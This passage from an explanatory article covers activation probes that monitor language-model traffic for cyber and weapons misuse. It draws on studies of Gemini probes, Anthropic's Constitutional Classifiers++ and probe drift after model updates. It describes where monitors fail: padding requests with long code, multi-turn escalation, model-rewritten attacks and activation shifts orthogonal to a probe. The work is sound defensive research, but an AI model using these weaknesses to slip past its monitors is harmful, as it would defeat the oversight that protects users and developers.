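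McKenzie and colleagues report the fine-tuned probes' scores only on the datasets that supplied the new samples. They had two other datasets, one on mental health and one of red-teaming prompts. Scores on these would have shown whether fine-tuning on medical records, for example, makes a probe worse at recognising a mental health crisis. The LessWrong experiment also tested only on-policy answers, so we can't tell whether the probe became worse at detecting the kind of off-policy examples that were removed from its training set.

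## Probes in deployed monitoring systems

A company that monitors live traffic can't train its probes on everything users send, and some inputs are too expensive to include. The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues is the most detailed public account of this problem, and its findings informed the probes Google runs in its products. The study's probes read prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

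The training set was small, with a published count of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The probes were also trained on hard negatives, which the count does not list separately. For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data.

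### Nine kinds of traffic

They then tested the probes on nine kinds of prompt, four of which were absent from both training and validation.

| Test set | Contents | In training | In validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Harmless everyday requests | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless questions about security | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Security conversations that never turn malicious | Yes | No |
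| Ordinary long prompts | Harmless coding requests with large amounts of code | No | No |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests selected by security experts | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that gradually turn malicious | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests with large amounts of code | No | No |
| Existing jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by known methods | No | No |
| Automated red-teaming | Short attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No |

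Even the kinds of prompts that were in the training set differed somewhat in the test set. The ordinary short prompts in the test set were all about coding and came from a different Google product than those in training. The validation prompts, which determined the threshold, included no coding.

The next table gives error rates in per cent. An error is a false alarm in the first four rows and a missed attack in the other five. The last column gives the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify each input.

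| Test set | Linear, average | Linear, highest running average | Attention | Attention in windows | Attention, long inputs in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
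| Short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 13.5 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 20.7 |

### Why long inputs defeat an average

The ordinary attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Each long attack was a short harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of code. The activations for the request itself may have changed little, but the probe averaged them with many more activations from the surrounding code.

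Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean score is 0.1, just above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is about the average length of the long harmless prompts, the mean score is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but this only postpones the problem. If $m$ harmful tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens each have an attention score $a$ higher than the rest, their share of the total weight is

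$$\frac{m e^a}{m e^a + (n-m)}.$$

With $m = 100$ and $a = 5$, the request gets 94% of the weight in the prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1.6% in the prompt of 900,000. For the request to get half the weight in the longer prompt, $a$ would have to be about 9.1. Training on short examples does little to produce such a large difference, because the probe already classifies them correctly with a smaller one.

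Taking the maximum removes this dependence on length, so the request scores 10 however much code surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax. It learns several ways of scoring a token, takes the highest score from each, and adds those scores together.

But a probe that keeps only the highest token score is also more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake as the prompt gets longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, the probe flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. One MultiMax probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, a problem that validation on short prompts could not have revealed.

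For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, which gives a stray token less influence. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although its training set contained no long examples. Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

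A better design can therefore close a gap in training coverage if the probe already recognises the harmful tokens and only combines their scores badly. The researchers still relied on long data, since they chose their designs knowing that long inputs were the problem. They also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program. It found a design similar to MultiMax, but the score it was optimising included errors on some long inputs. A developer who never tested on long prompts would have had no reason to stop averaging the token scores.

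Other evidence suggests that the advantage depends on the task. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares methods for detecting false claims in long answers. For one model, maximum pooling's lead over average pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the answer limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, although the prompts and the share of false answers also changed. Kramár and colleagues found that the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source.

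### The gaps that remained

Changing how the probe combines tokens helps less when the harm is spread over a conversation. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, although the training set included 41 examples of them, which may have been too few to make much difference. The linear probe that scores a conversation by its highest running average missed 5%, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations, so it was mostly detecting the subject of security. The published false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that they are based on only 61 harmless conversations and are therefore imprecise. The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would be seven conversations.

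The selected probe missed 2.4% of existing jailbreaks and 42% of the attacks from automated red-teaming, although both kinds were absent from its training data. One likely reason for the difference is that known jailbreak methods often leave much of the original request intact, while the red-teaming model rewrote it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed 21% of the rewritten attacks, so the difficulty is not confined to probes. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

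### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade can correct some of the probe's mistakes with a slower classifier. The cascade in the Gemini study passes any prompt that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags any that it scores above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the headline result, about 8% of prompts go to Flash, and the cascade makes fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which fits better with the paper's estimate that a cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

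The size of the improvement is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues plotted the results of many pairs of thresholds on the test data, and most of the error bars overlap. They report a weighted average error of 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Flash, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Applying these weights to the published error rates gives 4.2% and 3.1%, so the calculation must include a step that the paper does not describe.

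Whether the cascade helps with an uncovered kind of attack depends on where the probe scores it. If a share $a$ of these attacks falls below the lower threshold, a share $b$ falls between the two, and the language model misses a fraction $m$ of those it sees, the cascade misses

$$a + bm.$$

A better language model reduces only the second term. On the rewritten attacks, the probe misses 42% and Flash misses 21%. If half of the probe's misses score between the thresholds and Flash misses 21% of those, the total miss rate falls to about 25%, ignoring any attacks that the probe alone would catch but Flash lets through. If all of the probe's misses score below the lower threshold, the total miss rate stays at 42%.

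The worst case is an attack that shifts activations in a direction orthogonal to the probe's weights, because the probe scores it like harmless traffic. If 8% of harmless prompts go to the language model, only about 8% of these attacks will too. Widening the band between the thresholds would catch more of them, but the language model would use proportionally more compute.

### A training set generated from written rules

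Anthropic uses a similar cascade against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of the model as it writes its answer. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a language model fine-tuned as a classifier and combines its score with the probe's.

The developers produce the training data with the method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They write a "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable categories of content, and language models generate examples from it. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate more examples. Coverage therefore depends largely on the written categories, much as it depends on the list of kinds in Checkervarty's detailed prompt.

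Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchanges because using more did not improve it. Replacing the original labels with scores from a larger classifier also made little difference. Neither result rules out a benefit from new categories, since the additional exchanges came from the same dataset.

Developers can also use misuse found in practice to decide what else a probe should cover. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential cyber misuse in real time. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts it banned for violating its cyber policies, and it expanded its probes to cover high-risk behaviour found there. This adds kinds of misuse that a constitution's writers might not imagine, but only from people Anthropic had already caught.

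Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, though they do not report how much more often. A chemistry student may therefore face a higher risk of refusal than the 0.1% average.

In December 2025, the complete system ran as a "shadow deployment" on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

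The new figure is less of an improvement than a comparison with Anthropic's published figure for its first system would suggest. Anthropic gives 0.38% as the increase in refusals of harmless queries under that system, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Two later versions without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe's clearer benefit is a reduction in computation, as the system with the probe needs about an eighth as much as the least demanding version without one.

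### Attacks that nobody counts

Developers can measure computing costs and refusals directly from live traffic, but live traffic doesn't show how many attacks a monitor misses. A system with a refusal rate of 0.05% could have missed no attacks or several hundred.

Even a large random sample of unflagged exchanges cannot rule out many missed attacks. If reviewers read 10,000 and found no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, because $(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000}$ is about 0.05. At that rate, there would be 30 missed attacks per 100,000 exchanges, compared with 50 refusals. Neither company's paper reports such a sample.

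Google's paper gives error rates on test sets but no results from the probes after deployment. Its harmless prompts include real user traffic, but its attacks come from security experts and language models. Google and Anthropic both evaluated their own systems and kept the main training data private, so outsiders can't check which kinds of attack the probes were trained to detect. Outside organisations red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system, but the published figures are Anthropic's own.

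### When the model changes under the probe

A probe can also lose coverage after training, even if the traffic stays the same, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of activations from one version of the language model. If the developer updates the model, the same text may produce different activations, and the old weights may no longer detect the same behaviours.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of model update. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

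Quantization did little harm to the probes. Only 1.9% lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none fell below 0.70. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 43% lost at least 0.05 and 14% fell below 0.70. The share losing at least 0.05 rose to 54% when the model had already been quantized before fine-tuning.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. The changes below are medians over all the updates, including quantization.

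| Probe's task | Original AUROC | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Share losing at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

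The high-stakes probes' AUROC fell only slightly, but they had the largest drop in recall at the strict threshold. Duan's high-stakes examples came from templates, so the drop could differ on real conversations.

In most cases, the updated models' activations still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on those activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases he checked. The developer can reuse the labelled text and only needs to collect the new model's activations for it.

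Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The probes for personal information did much better than that minimum, scoring 0.853–0.861 after the repair, compared with 0.855 originally. The map can only restore what the probe could detect before the update, so if fine-tuning gives the model a new way to misbehave, the developer still has to find examples of it.

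"Anchored" probes may avoid some of this maintenance. They describe an activation by its relation to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples, and these relations change less than the activations themselves when an update moves all the activations in a similar way. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which tests these probes, also reports that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests damages ordinary probes far more than quantization does. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss for anchored probes that combined six layers was between 0.1 and 1.2 points across the updates, and none became stale by the paper's criterion.
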